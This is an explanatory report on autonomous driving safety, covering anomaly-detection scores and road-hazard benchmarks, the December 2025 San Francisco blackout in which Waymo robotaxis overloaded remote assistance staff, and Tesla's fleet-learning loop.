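Training adds to the problem because it teaches a model to tell known classes such as "person" and "car" apart from each other, but not from everything else. An object can lie far on the "person" side of the boundary between these two classes without resembling any person in the training images. The model's confidence tends to increase with distance from the boundary.

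Engineers calibrate a model's confidence so that, for example, about 90 per cent of the predictions it makes with 90 per cent confidence are correct. But they check this on familiar kinds of data, so a model can be well calibrated on pedestrians and cars and still be wrong about an unfamiliar object such as a tiger. A common correction divides all the scores by the same constant. This lowers confidence for familiar and unfamiliar objects alike, so it can't separate them.

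### Five ways to score unfamiliarity

Most remedies compute a score for each pixel or image and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The simplest uses the maximum softmax probability:

*s* = 1 − maxₖ *p*ₖ

This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities. It works when the model gives similar probabilities to several classes for an unfamiliar object. In the table, this method gives 0.003 for both objects.

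The energy score uses the size of the scores, which softmax cancels out:

*E* = −ln Σₖ e^(*z*ₖ)

A higher energy means a less familiar input, so the energy separates the two rows of the table. It fails if an unfamiliar object produces a high score for some class, as the tiger may have done for "person".

A third method looks at an earlier stage of the model, where the image has become a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features *x* of a new input lie from the average *μ* of a known class, allowing for the usual spread *S* of that class:

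*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Another version stores the features of all the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to the 50th nearest stored ones. In both versions, a new road surface can shift the features as much as a new object does.

Engineers can also train several models separately and measure how much they disagree. Let *H* be the entropy of a set of probabilities, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is zero when one class has all the probability. The disagreement is then

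*I* = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction)

If one model gives "person" a probability of 1 and another gives "car" a probability of 1, the average prediction is 50/50 and *I* is 0.69. If both models give 50/50, *I* is zero, because both predictions show the same ambiguity. The method needs several runs per image and misses any mistake that all the models share, which is a real risk for models trained on the same photographs.

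Mask-based segmentation models allow a fifth approach. They first propose whole regions of the image and then classify each region. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, found that most of the model's internal region proposers specialise in one class and vote for it more or less independently. If *L*ₖ is the total vote for class *k* at a pixel, their "rejected by all" score is

RbA = −Σₖ tanh(*L*ₖ)

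A pixel that gets almost no votes from any proposer scores close to 0, the maximum. A pixel with a full vote of 1 for "road" scores −0.76. A pixel on the edge between road and pavement, with a vote of 0.5 for each, scores −0.92, so it looks familiar. The maximum softmax probability often flags such edges as unfamiliar because neither class has a high probability.

### Lost cargo, pasted animals and photographs from the web

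Researchers compare these methods on three main sets of road images. The oldest comes from *Lost and Found*, by Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), most of whom worked for the carmaker Daimler. They placed 37 types of object, including a pallet and a football, on streets and in car parks and recorded 112 video sequences with a pair of cameras. They labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) counts 42 types of object in the set and mentions a category of "emotional hazards", such as animals and toys.

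Pinggera and colleagues wrote a program that detected objects without trying to recognise them. It compared two camera views and tested whether each patch of the image fitted a flat road or something standing up from it. It detected objects just 5 cm high from 20 metres away. A car travelling at about 30 mph can stop in that distance if it brakes firmly after a half-second delay. The program processed up to 20 images per second.

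Fishyscapes, a 2019 benchmark from Blum and colleagues, has three parts. The first consists of Cityscapes images with pasted-in objects that Cityscapes lacks, such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes. The second uses new objects from the web and was meant to change every three months, so that developers could not tune a detector to a fixed set. The third reuses images from Lost and Found, but leaves out scenes in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, since both occur in Cityscapes.

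*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs and keeps the labels secret. Its anomaly track has 100 images from the web. An anomaly is anything that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, so a car in a new colour doesn't count. The obstacle track has 327 images from Switzerland and Germany, some taken at night or in snow, and any object on the road counts as an obstacle, whatever its class.

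The two standard measures are average precision and the false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection. Average precision summarises the share of flagged pixels that belong to anomalies as the threshold varies. A perfect score is 100, while random scoring would get about 14 on the anomaly track, where the objects are large, and 0.3 on the obstacle track. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous ones.

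### Results from 2021 to 2026

The table includes PEBAL, which builds on the energy score, and maximised entropy, which trains a model to give uncertain predictions on unrelated images. The last two rows are from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) and *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Anomaly track: average precision | Anomaly track: false positives | Obstacle track: average precision | Obstacle track: false positives |
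|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 72.0% | 15.7 | 16.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 87.0% | 20.9 | 13.1% |
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 91.1% | 1.1 | 77.2% |
| PEBAL | 49.1 | 40.8% | 5.0 | 12.7% |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 15.0% | 85.1 | 0.8% |
| RbA | 94.5 | 4.6% | 95.1 | 0.1% |
| LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5% | 90.6 | 0.07% |
| SAFe | 95.9 | 4.1% | 95.5 | 0.04% |

The simple scores were barely usable in 2021. The ensemble did only slightly better than chance on the anomaly track. The big improvement came from including unrelated objects in the training examples, and later from classifying whole regions and using models pre-trained on very large image collections. LARAD has the highest average precision on the anomaly track, although UNO, a 2024 method, has a lower false positive rate there, at 2.0 per cent.

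Differences of a point or two at the top of the table mean little, because published scores don't always agree. Mu and colleagues list lower figures for RbA, 90.9 and 91.8. For a method called PixOOD, Delić and colleagues report an average precision of 40.6 on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, while Mu and colleagues report 93.6 and cite a later version of the method.

Results on a newer benchmark, ISSU, suggest that the high scores do not carry over to new surroundings. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods needed improvement in unfamiliar domains and on small and large objects. Trained on Cityscapes alone, SAFe still reaches 93.8 on ISSU's single images of road obstacles, but its average precision on general anomalies is only 32.1, compared with 58.8 when trained on ISSU's own images. The best Cityscapes-trained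 method in the general anomaly comparison scores 56.4, with a false-positive rate of 81 per cent.

Even SAFe's 0.04 per cent on the obstacle track is less reassuring than it looks, because it is a share of pixels. In a two-megapixel image where the road fills two fifths of the frame, that is about 300 wrongly flagged pixels, while the smallest real obstacles in the test cover about 50. Counting regions gives a better idea of how many alarms a car would get. Chan and colleagues did this for the 2021 methods and found that maximised entropy missed 136 of 388 obstacles and flagged 151 false regions, about one for every two images.

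The methods also differ in speed. LARAD processes almost 14 images per second on a powerful graphics card, while SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image. A car at 25 mph travels 86 metres in that time. In its present form, SAFe is better suited to searching recordings than to driving.

### Fog over lost cargo

Fog or an unfamiliar city changes the whole image, not just one object in it. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (October 2025), Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann tested detectors for both kinds of change. They define a corner case as a sample that has almost no probability under the training data. By this definition, a situation stops being a corner case once developers add enough examples of it to the training data. They object to older lists of corner cases based on what people find difficult. One of these lists includes traffic jams, although some level 3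 systems operate only in traffic jams.

The study used two existing segmentation models, U3HS and Prior2Former, to recognise unfamiliar objects. For whole images, it averaged each image's features and measured how unusual the result was, either by its distance to the 50th nearest training image or with a statistical model fitted to all the training images. The training images came from Cityscapes, which contains no images of bad weather.

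The statistical model recognised real images of fog, rain, snow and night with a false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent detection, and images from India with a rate of 0.8 per cent. Averaging each model's own uncertainty over all the pixels failed, with false-positive rates of 90 to 100 per cent. The uncertainty score was designed for small local anomalies, which averaging hides.

Thin artificial fog on Cityscapes images was harder to detect than thick fog, but it also reduced accuracy less. In the table, accuracy is the average overlap between the regions Prior2Former predicted and the correct regions.

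| Fog density | False positives at 95% detection of fog | Accuracy of Prior2Former |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 84% | 75.8 |
| 0.01 | 45% | 73.6 |
| 0.02 | 7% | 68.5 |

The researchers then added the same fog to Lost and Found, so that each image had both an unfamiliar object and unfamiliar weather. U3HS's average precision for the objects fell from 55.8 in clear air to 50.1 in the densest fog, and its false positives rose from 26 to 41 per cent. Prior2Former hardly changed, with false positives rising from 17 to 18 per cent. Detecting the fog itself was much harder than on Cityscapes, with a false-positive rate of 48 per cent instead of 7 at the highest density. The study doesn't isolate the reason, but Lost and Found shows car parks and side streets that already differ from the training images.

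A fog detector tuned on one set of streets may therefore need retuning on another. The results also suggest that a detector should recognise when the vehicle's software is likely to fail, rather than when conditions are unfamiliar, because thin fog is unfamiliar but almost harmless.

Models can also fail in scenes that look normal. Bogdoll (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared two models trained differently for the same task and looked for places where they disagreed. The disagreements exposed systematic failures, most often in normal-looking scenes. A run-time monitor, which is software that watches for such failures while the vehicle drives, will miss many of them if it measures only how unusual the input is. Comparing an object's predicted and observed motion is another check that does not depend on the object looking strange, and it could have helped in Tempe.

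### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a detector checks ten images per second and raises a false alarm on one ordinary image in 1,000. An anomaly appears once in five hours of driving and stays in view for three seconds, and the detector flags 95 per cent of the images that show it.

Five hours contain 180,000 images, of which 30 show the anomaly. The detector flags about 28 of those and about 180 ordinary ones. In general, if *b* is the share of images with an anomaly, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged image is a real one is

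*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

In this case, 14 per cent of the flags are correct. The result is worse when counted by event, because all 28 correct flags belong to a single anomaly. If the false alarms are scattered, the car gets one every 100 seconds on average, or about 180 for each real event.

Most systems would therefore wait for several flagged images before reacting. If errors in successive images were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. Waiting for the third image would delay the reaction by only 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels about 2 metres.

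In practice, errors in successive images are not independent, because whatever causes an error in one image usually looks much the same a tenth of a second later. LARAD, for example, wrongly flagged distant mountains and a carriage in its test images. If a false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of continuing into the next image, the 180 flagged images form about 36 separate episodes, 23 of which last at least three images.

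| Flagged images required in a row | False alarms in 5 hours | Least added delay | Distance covered at 25 mph | Chance of catching the anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | none | none | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 23 | 0.2 s | 2 m | nearly 100% |
| 17 | 1 | 1.6 s | 18 m | 69% |

To reduce false alarms to one every five hours, the system must wait for 17 flagged images in a row before raising an alarm. This delays the alarm by at least 1.6 seconds, and the system misses nearly a third of the real anomalies because a single unflagged image restarts the count. If it required only 14 of the last 17 images to be flagged, for example, it would miss fewer anomalies but raise more false alarms.

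Tracking an object across images helps assign the count to the right object, although a tracker will also follow a shadow. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) measures both the detection and the tracking of unknown objects.

A second sensor with different weaknesses can remove more false episodes than waiting can. If lidar wrongly confirmed only one in 100 of the camera's false episodes, the 36 would fall to about one in 14 hours, with hardly any delay. A shadow or a drawing on the road has no height, so lidar should often be able to rule it out. The three main benchmarks can't test this because they contain only camera images. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, by Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), provides a set of road anomalies recorded with both lidar and cameras, in sequences rather than single images.

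### Ordinary objects with unusual meanings

A road worker holding up a stop sign consists of a person and a traffic sign, which are both Cityscapes classes, so there is no particular reason to expect any of the five scores to be high. Under the rules of the anomaly track in SegmentMeIfYouCan, raising no alarm would be correct. A car whose detector got a perfect score on that track could still drive past the worker, or through the yellow emergency tape that Koopman and Widen describe.

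LARAD partly addresses this problem by detecting ordinary objects in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone that is harmless on the pavement but an obstacle in the lane. Mu and colleagues argue that most detectors miss such objects because they look for strange textures. They cut objects out of Cityscapes images, moved them onto the road and removed implausible results by hand, which left more than 6,000 training images. Adding these images raised average precision on a separate anomaly test from 92.1 to 94.1. The improvement is modest and concerns an object's location more than its meaning. The detector may flag a cone in the lane, but it doesn't infer that a row of cones closes the lane.

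Vision-language models seem a natural next step because they learn from images together with text, but in 2026 the road-anomaly tests that use them mostly concern strange objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that adding vision-language features to an existing detector raised its average precision on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes from 46.0 to 69.5. An earlier method, VL4AD, compares parts of the image with a list of concepts that someone must write in advance. It scores 78.7 on the obstacle track, well below SAFe's 95.5.

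SAFe uses language more narrowly. It uses a segmentation model to mark everything that matches "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky", and then cancels any alarm in those areas. This removes many false alarms, such as those caused by drawings on the road. But if the model includes a small obstacle in "road", the alarm for that obstacle is cancelled too. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, this step raised average precision from 77.2 to 81.3, but it also raised the false positive rate at 95 per cent detection from 6.7 to 11.0 per cent. Cancelled alarms for real obstacles would explain that pattern, because the threshold must then be very low to reach 95 per cent detection.

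These figures are weak evidence of how well a vision-language model would interpret the worker's sign. To read the sign correctly, the model must work out who is holding it, which side faces the car and whether the instruction applies to the car's lane. A test of this would need scenes labelled with the right response, such as "wait" or "use the other lane", rather than with outlines of strange objects.

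Slowness matters less for this kind of hazard than for debris, because a car can wait several seconds at roadworks but not in front of a pallet on a fast road. An obvious design would combine a fast detector with a slower model that interprets difficult scenes. If the slower model ran only after the fast detector raised an alarm, it would miss the worker, because the fast detector does not flag that scene as unusual. The slower model would therefore have to check scenes regularly, and the low base rate of hazards would again lead to many false alarms. A model that checked every two seconds and misread 1 per cent of ordinary scenes would produce 18 false alarms an hour.

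### What the vehicle should do with an alarm

These detectors make a car safer only if the driving software responds to them. Delić and colleagues leave the connection to the vehicle's controls for future work, and the benchmarks measure how accurately a detector marks pixels without testing whether the car avoids a collision. Any response also has to account for the fact that most alarms are false.

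As with moving off after a collision, developers have to weigh the harm from reacting against the harm from not reacting, taking into account the chance that the danger is real. With 36 false episodes for every real one, that chance is below 3 per cent. This is enough to justify easing off the accelerator, which delays the car by a few seconds, but it may not justify braking hard in front of a following car.

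Slowing down is therefore the best first response in most traffic. With half a second of delay and firm braking, a car needs about 15 metres to stop from 25 mph, but only about 7 metres from 15 mph. Slowing also gives the detector more images before the car reaches the object, which recovers some of the time lost to filtering. If the alarm is false, the car speeds up again.

The car can also leave more room around an object, which requires knowing where the object is and how far it extends, but not what it is. Sometimes the car can only get past by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line. Bogdoll trained driving software to make controlled exceptions to traffic rules for anomalies it had already detected. Such exceptions make sense only when the evidence is strong, because a false alarm would make the car cross the line unnecessarily.

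Remote staff are most useful when the object is clear but its meaning is not, as with the worker's sign, because a person can usually interpret the scene at a glance. But if each of 1,000 cars raised seven false alarms an hour, staff would receive 7,000 calls an hour, so the software has to filter alarms before passing them on.

A car should stop only when the evidence is strongest or the potential harm is greatest, as with an unidentified object that blocks the lane or possible contact with a person. Stopping is a poor response to an alarm about the whole scene. In dense fog, for example, stopping in the lane doesn't get the car out of the fog, and drivers behind may not see it in time. The car should slow down to suit how far its sensors can detect obstacles, then leave the road at the first safe place.

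## San Francisco 2025: a power cut and too many calls for help

A robotaxi that requests help from remote staff depends on someone being free to answer. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to handle dark signals, and they got through most of the affected junctions without trouble. But they sent so many requests for confirmation that the remote staff fell behind, and cars stood at junctions waiting for answers.

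The fullest accounts are two filings with California's Public Utilities Commission. One is from Waymo (2026). The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), also gives the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo robotaxi blocking traffic and have to move it |
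| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped robotaxi, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a robotaxi blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service until the next day |
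| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time |

Waymo says its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first few hours, but the city's records show at least some warnings. Besides the robotaxi at the substation, Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* mentions a complaint at about 2:30 p.m. that another was standing at a dark signal. Dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders around 3 p.m.

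Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says this figure includes stops in ordinary congestion. Some later accounts wrongly describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After over 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the remaining cases people had to retrieve it. Waymo did not disclose how long the stops lasted or how many requests its staff received.

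The city counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff were too busy to record every incident. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold, including most of one that lasted 53 minutes.

The suspension at 5:55 p.m. stopped new rides but did not free the cars already stuck. Cars returning to a depot presumably had to cross more dark junctions.

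### What remote staff see and decide

Waymo's remote staff answer requests from the cars' software rather than watching particular cars. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), the software sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could proceed confidently. The request goes to a free agent with the right certification, who answers it and is then free to take another.

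According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the recordings. Most requests are questions, such as which lane is closed by an odd arrangement of cones at roadworks. The agent can also propose a path around an obstacle or tell the car to use a certain lane. The software checks a proposed path against current sensor data and can delay or reject it.

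Agents cannot steer or brake. Specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had done this only in training.

A small staff can support a large fleet because an answer normally takes seconds, and the software usually resolves its question before one arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Half of them work in the Philippines, which worried San Francisco's supervisors at a hearing in March 2026. Waymo replied that the agents' location had made no difference during the outage. Its figures support this, since a signal between a car and staff abroad typically takes a quarter of a second, which can't explain waits of several minutes.

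### A sensible check for one car

Drivers in California must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, says its cars follow this rule and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The cars "may occasionally request a confirmation check" before crossing.

For a single car, the check makes sense. A signal that looks dark may be working but hidden by glare, and driving through a red light could kill someone. A police officer may also be directing traffic. Compared with those risks, a few seconds' delay is minor. The software faced what Madala and Do call a known unknown, and it stopped and called for help, as developers would want.

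But waiting causes more disruption when many cars are waiting for the same staff. Waymo had introduced the check when its fleet was small, and says it had worked in smaller outages. The company had designed the cars to wait until an agent answered, so when answers took minutes instead of seconds, some cars stayed at the junction.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith objects to counting such a stop as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a car that pauses in a busy lane where a human driver would not may belong at level 3 of the automation scale rather than level 4. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if remote staff did not answer its request. Waymo's cars can also find a place to pull over if they lose their connection, but the company's account of the outage does not mention a similar fallback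 for late answers.

### How one cause overloads a queue

Waymo does not publish its request rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. A company has 600 robotaxis in a city and 10 remote agents. Each car sends one request an hour on average, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The fleet therefore sends 10 requests a minute, and the agents can answer 20.

As long as the requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in the same minute only about once every ten hours. About 4 per cent of requests arrive when all the agents are busy, and those wait 6 seconds on average. The agents are idle half the time, so a manager might conclude that the company employs too many.

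Then the power fails across the city, and each moving car sends a request every 10 minutes. The total jumps to 60 a minute, three times what the agents can answer. Cars that are waiting do not send new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. If *M* cars are still moving, they send *M*/10 requests a minute, and the queue is stable when

*M* / 10 = 20

That leaves 200 cars moving and 400 standing still. At 20 answers a minute, each stopped car waits about 20 minutes. About 250 cars are already waiting after the first ten minutes.

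| Invented example | Agents | Requests from each moving car | Cars awaiting an answer | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10 | One an hour | 5 | 30 seconds |
| Power cut | 10 | One every 10 minutes | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 20 | One every 10 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| Power cut, a quarter of the requests | 10 | One every 40 minutes | 8 | 34 seconds |

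Doubling the staff would still leave a third of the fleet stopped. Cutting requests works much better here because it brings demand back below what ten agents can handle.

Waymo's real pool of agents serves several cities, so those who normally help cars in Phoenix could take requests from San Francisco. This would ease a surge in one city but might slow answers elsewhere. But the example is too optimistic in leaving out the traffic behind each waiting car. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many. If agents answer in order of arrival, a car blocking an ambulance may wait behind hundreds that block nobody.

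Sudden surges are a familiar problem in queueing theory. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) applied the theory to remote support for automated vehicles, though each of its batches comes from a single vehicle that sends many possible futures to many helpers at once.

### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues in his 2026 essay on edge cases that robotaxis still need remote assistance to be viable for general use, and that the safety of that assistance depends on four conditions.

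The vehicle has to recognise when it needs help. Koopman considers this a huge technical challenge, because machine-learning models tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar input. On 20 December, the cars did request help, if anything too often, since many of the checks concerned a rule the software already followed. Koopman's condition covers only requests that a vehicle fails to make, so it does not limit unnecessary ones.

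The remote assistant also has to understand the situation, which may mean reviewing what happened before the request. Nothing published suggests that Waymo's agents misread a junction, but an agent looking through one car's cameras could not see that many requests had the same cause. Someone with an overview of all the requests could have dealt with many of them together.

The system failed on the third condition, which is that the assistant has enough time and control to solve the problem. Requests came in faster than the assistants could handle them. A deputy chief of the city's fire department also told the March hearing that remote assistants sometimes cannot move a stopped car, even when firefighters get through to them (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

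Finally, dangerous mistakes by agents have to be rare because the software often cannot catch them. If the software cannot determine whether a light is red and the agent wrongly says it is green, the car has little basis for rejecting the answer. There is no public evidence of such a mistake during the outage, but a long queue puts agents under pressure to hurry. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a separate case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

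All four conditions concern a single request, so a company could meet them on an ordinary day and still be overwhelmed when hundreds of cars need help at once. Koopman raises that danger separately and urges companies to have enough staff for surges. He told Fortune that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. An earlier suspension would probably have helped, but operations were not solely to blame, because the software was designed to let cars wait indefinitely at a junction.

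### Fewer requests, more decisions alone

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two main changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. At the March hearing, the company apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it did not say how many people it had added. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo also described a system for ranking problems by urgency.

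The city complains that Waymo's cars stood in the way of ambulances and fire engines. Waymo maintains that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the state commission to address, because its cars recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases. This is a fair defence of the recognition software, but it does not answer the city's complaint.

Marking a blackout can make the software's decisions more reliable as well as faster. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and that the software mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one. Only about one in eleven of the signals that look dark to the software is actually dark, so it is worth checking. In a blackout where 90 per cent of signals are out, the same software would be right about a dark-looking signal 99.99 per cent of the time.

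This works only while the mark is accurate, and power may return to some streets before others. If an area stays marked after its signals are working again, ten out of eleven signals that look dark there are actually lit, and the software may treat a red light as a four-way stop. Every car in the area would have the same wrong information, much as the two robotaxis in Phoenix had the same flaw.

The mark also doesn't account for an officer's hand signals or a driver who goes out of turn. Suppose the software would be wrong at one in 1,000 of the crossings where it used to request a check, and agents would catch nine in ten of those errors. Dropping 2,000 checks would then raise the expected number of wrong crossings from 0.2 to 2. That increase may be acceptable in a city-wide blackout if it keeps junctions clear, but there is little reason to accept it in a small outage, when agents can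 answer within seconds. The best threshold for requesting help therefore depends on how long the answer will take.

A company can also reduce the number of cars instead of the number of requests per car. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This avoids leaving more decisions to the software, though it takes time to get cars off the road.

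Outsiders cannot judge how well any company has struck this balance. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Waymo says only that requests per mile have fallen materially.

### Planning for an earthquake

Other people had foreseen the main elements of the outage, which Waymo called a "novel challenge". Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency planning that covers overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for emergencies. Waymo also had its own warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called its hotline five times during another emergency in San Francisco. The calls lasted 38 minutes in total and got no effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

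Since then, a single cause has stopped many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service before heavy rain and unusually high tides arrived (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026). Pausing in advance keeps cars from getting stuck, but it requires a forecast.

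An earthquake would come with little or no warning, while the cars were on the road. It could also cut them off from their remote staff, and then extra agents would not help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, though Waymo attributes its delays to the number of requests. Cars therefore need a fallback that works without a reply from staff, such as clearing the junction and parking out of the way. Developers would have to test that manoeuvre carefully, since Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. After an earthquake, rubble might cover the kerb, or the street might be an evacuation route.

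SFMTA wants the state to require companies to write emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, have called for additional permit requirements for large fleets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

Since July 2026, California law has required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. Under new rules described by Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can also order robotaxis out of an area, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. On 20 December, such an order would not have freed a car still waiting for an answer at a dark signal unless its software treated the order as permission to move.

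## Collecting rare events from customers' cars

Robotaxi companies learn from fleets of at most a few thousand cars. A carmaker can collect rare events from millions of customers' cars and use those events to improve the software in every car, a practice known as fleet learning. Tesla is the best-known example. Many of its cars offer Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. That makes it a level 2 driver-assistance system, not an ADS. About 3.2 million cars in the United States offer FSD, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

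### One turn of the loop

Suppose a truck is carrying switched-off traffic lights, a case that the newsletter Dynamically Typed brought up when it described Tesla's method. The software of the car behind may detect a set of traffic lights that never comes any closer. Fleet learning would deal with this in seven steps:

1. An engineer writes a *trigger*, a condition that the software checks while a car is driving. Here it could be "a traffic light that moves with the traffic".
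2. When a car meets the condition, it saves a few seconds of video and other data.
3. The car uploads the recording if its owner has agreed to share data and the connection allows it.
4. Large neural networks in a data centre label the recording, and people check and correct the labels. The lights now count as cargo.
5. Engineers add the recording and similar ones to the training data and retrain the car's network. They also turn its wrong predictions into tests for later versions.
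6. They send the new network to customers' cars in *shadow mode*, in which it processes live images but does not control the car. The software compares its output with that of the old network, with other sensors and with what the driver does.
7. If the new network does well, the company releases it. If not, engineers adjust the triggers to collect more of the cases it got wrong, and the loop starts again.

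Shadow mode lets a company try out a network on real roads without the risk of letting it drive. But a disagreement does not show whether the network or the driver was right, because drivers make mistakes too. The comparison also covers only the first moments of a disagreement, because if the network would have braked and the driver kept going, all later images come from a drive without braking.

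### Seven rounds in 2021

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's chief AI scientist, described this loop at a computer vision conference in June 2021. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), Tesla wanted to estimate the distance and speed of objects from camera images alone so it could drop radar. The team spent four months developing more than 200 triggers and went through the loop seven times. Some triggers detected disagreement between two cameras, or between the cameras and the radar. Others detected particular situations, such as a tunnel entrance or a car with something on its roof.

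The result was a million clips of ten seconds each, with 6 billion labelled objects. They took up 1.5 petabytes.

Labelling after the drive can use footage from later moments. If a cloud of dust hides a car for a second, the car may be visible before and after, and the labelling network can process the video forwards and backwards to work out where the car was. Tesla also used radar data to check the labels.

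Karpathy said that with a large, clean and diverse dataset, "success is guaranteed". But nobody can check whether a dataset is diverse enough to include kinds of event they have not thought of. When a listener asked whether software could write the triggers, Karpathy doubted it, because general triggers would not match the network's actual errors and a person had to sense that tunnels, for example, would be a problem. A specific trigger can therefore collect examples of a hazard quickly, but only after somebody suspects that hazard.

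Tesla had already begun to ship cars without radar, which Karpathy said was starting to "contribute noise". Without radar, the cars also lacked a sensor that could reveal their cameras' mistakes on the road.

Tesla has since added a simulator to the method. Merritt, who follows Tesla on social media, summarized a later talk by the company's AI chief. According to this second-hand account, Tesla considers evaluation the hardest part, because a network may do well on recordings and then fail on the road. The company builds test sets that concentrate on edge cases, and it has trained a world model that generates the views of all eight cameras. Engineers can use the model to replay an old failure with new software or to add a pedestrian to a recorded scene. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports that this 2026 release refined the handling of rare edge cases.

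### What triggers find and miss

| Trigger | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Near misses in which the driver or the software reacted late | Dangers to which neither reacted, and violations without braking, such as passing a stopped school bus |
| Driver takes over | Mistakes the driver noticed | Mistakes the driver overlooked or tolerated |
| Disagreement between networks or sensors | Errors that only one of them makes | Errors they share |
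| A particular situation, such as a tunnel | More examples of a suspected problem | Situations nobody has thought of |
| Crash | Impacts that the car registers and reports | Crashes that destroy its connection, and everything short of a crash |

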